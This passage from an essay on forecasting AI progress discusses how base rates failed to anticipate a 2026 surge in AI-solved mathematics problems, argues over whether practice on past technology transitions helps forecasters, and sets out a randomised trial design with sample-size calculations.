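Base rates would have been a poor guide to recent progress in mathematics, even though mathematicians keep good records of their unsolved problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a full year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved in total from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous problem of all.

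Someone using even the record rate of four a year would have expected two solutions in six months. If solutions arrived independently at that rate, the chance of 32 or more would be about 2 in 10^27, which gives that forecast a logarithmic score of −61. Another forecaster might have used the same base rate but allowed a 5% chance that something would change it and, if so, a 10% chance of at least 32 solutions. That forecaster would have given the outcome a 0.5% chance overall and scored −5.3. This is still a bad forecast, and it improves on the first only because of the 5%, which the forecaster could not have derived by counting past solutions.

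People who knew AI well didn't predict it either. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize standing by about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%.

The base rate failed because it counted solutions per year, and the amount of effort in a year had changed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses OpenAI's October release, for which a model attempted about 4,000 problems. The model completely solved about 234, or 6%, and made partial progress on others. The paper estimates, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, a developer can attempt thousands of problems at once, while a mathematician may spend years on one. One version of Davidson's model allows for this kind of change by counting trials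 by computing power instead of by years.

Counting attempts would not have been enough, though, because nobody knew in advance how often an AI attempt would succeed. The surge also extended beyond problems that a computer can settle by searching for a counterexample. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, and djbinder found a similar share among AI solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly below the share among human solutions.

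### Whether history teaches the right lesson about breaks

The case for retrodiction is that past transitions contain the same kind of failure. In the factory exercise, even the corrected model failed in the 1920s, when owners abandoned engines they had previously kept. A forecaster who had studied several such cases would learn to ask what was holding a rate steady and whether that could change. In mathematics, the scarcity of experts' time had held the rate steady, and by July 2025 AI had reached gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

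This is a good argument for giving more probability to breaks. For example, answering 5% instead of 0% raises the Brier score (lower is better) by 0.0025 when no break occurs and lowers it by 0.0975 when one does. Answering 5% therefore gives a better average score if more than one in forty such breaks happens.

But a practice set made up of famous transitions contains far more breaks than a fair sample would, for the same reason that it contains too many successes. A forecaster trained on it might have expected a sudden boom in carbon capture. Forecasters who know that breaks happen also don't know when the next one will come. Someone who had learned to expect one break per field per century would have put the chance of one in mathematics in 2026 at only about 1%.

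The case against retrodiction is that it would teach forecasters to expect the wrong pace of change. Electrification took decades because factories needed cheap power, new machine tools and new buildings. A mathematical problem, however, is solved once someone has checked the proof, even if mathematics departments don't reorganise. A forecaster who had spent a year studying electric motors might well have looked at AI's early results in mathematics and expected the rest to take another twenty years. djbinder considers what happened in mathematics unprecedented in the history of science and suggests that the nearest comparison is AlphaGo's defeat of professional Go players, which no list of economic transitions would include.

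So far, the pace of past transitions has been a much better guide to AI's economic effects than to its abilities. Todd notes that most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Spending and revenue have grown faster. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July.

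A forecaster can use both lessons by treating AI's capabilities and its adoption as separate questions. What AI will be able to do in 2030 depends mostly on research and computing, and the factory record is little help in predicting it. Practice on old transitions could plausibly help with predicting how long firms will take to rebuild their work around AI, which is similar to the question David addressed by comparing the dynamo with the computer. Transformative AI requires both capability and adoption, so a forecaster trained only on adoption might be overconfident about capability.

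### A trial that would settle part of it

These arguments predict opposite results, and a randomised trial could test them. The organiser would assign people by lottery to one of three groups:

- **Transition retrodiction**, with scored questions about how fast technologies spread in little-known places and industries.
- **Ordinary calibration practice**, with general-knowledge questions, the same number of hours and the same kind of feedback.
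- **No practice.**

Everyone would then forecast the same fifty or so AI questions, all resolving within a year. The most important comparison is between retrodiction and calibration practice, because it isolates what the history adds. A trial with only an idle control group could mislead because, as Sala and Gobet's review shows, people often do better after any engaging activity. The idle group is still useful, because without it a tie between the other two could mean that both kinds of practice work or that neither does.

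The number of people needed depends on the difference in average Brier score that the organiser wants to detect, d, and on the standard deviation of scores between forecasters, s. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² ≈ 16 × s² / d²

With an assumed difference of 0.02 and a spread of 0.08, n is 16 × 0.0064 / 0.0004, or 256 people per group.

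| Difference to detect | Spread between forecasters | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 114 | 342 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 256 | 768 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 576 | 1,728 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1,024 | 3,072 |

A difference of 0.02 is optimistic because it is close to the largest effect in the Good Judgment Project, where people trained and forecast in the same field. If only half of that carried over to AI, a trial with 256 people per group would have about a 29% chance of detecting it, so a null result would be only weak evidence that the skill doesn't carry over. If a fifth of participants dropped out, the organiser would have to recruit 320 per group to finish with 256.

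A forecasting test before the practice begins would reduce these numbers. If scores on it correlated at 0.5 with the final scores, adjusting for them would cut the required sample by a quarter, to 192 per group.

Everyone should answer every question in the same week, to avoid the problem Hauenstein and colleagues raised. The organiser also has to decide how to handle AI assistance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now probably match superforecasters on that benchmark. If participants copied an AI system's answers, the groups would score the same whatever they had learned. Supervised sessions would prevent this. Alternatively, the organiser could show everyone the same AI forecast and test whether training helps people improve on it, which is closer to how people will forecast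 from now on.

The questions should resolve on published figures, not on what a panel will later believe. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error in how it had presented a question of the second kind. The set of questions should cover abilities, adoption and consequences. For consequences, the organiser could borrow from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asked the panel about financial losses from cybercrime. Scoring each type separately would show whether retrodiction improves forecasts of adoption but worsens forecasts of abilities, as the argument about pace implies.

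The hardest problem is that all the questions cover the same year of AI progress. Suppose retrodiction makes people more cautious, so they say 30% where the others say 40%. If 25% of the events happen, the retrodiction group scores 0.19 and the others 0.21, where lower is better. If 45% happen, it scores 0.27 and the others 0.25. The same training would look helpful after a slow year and harmful after a fast one, and the gap of 0.02 in each case is the difference the trial was designed to detect. Recruiting more people would make the misleading result look more certain without correcting it.

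The organiser could reduce this problem by including questions that the general pace doesn't decide, such as which of two industries will report the larger rise in AI use. Repeating the trial in other years would help more, but takes longer. Asking every participant for a few ten-year forecasts would also be worthwhile, because a win within the year wouldn't show which group to trust about the 2030s. In the existential risk tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks. These forecasts would take a few minutes to make, and someone could score them in 2036.
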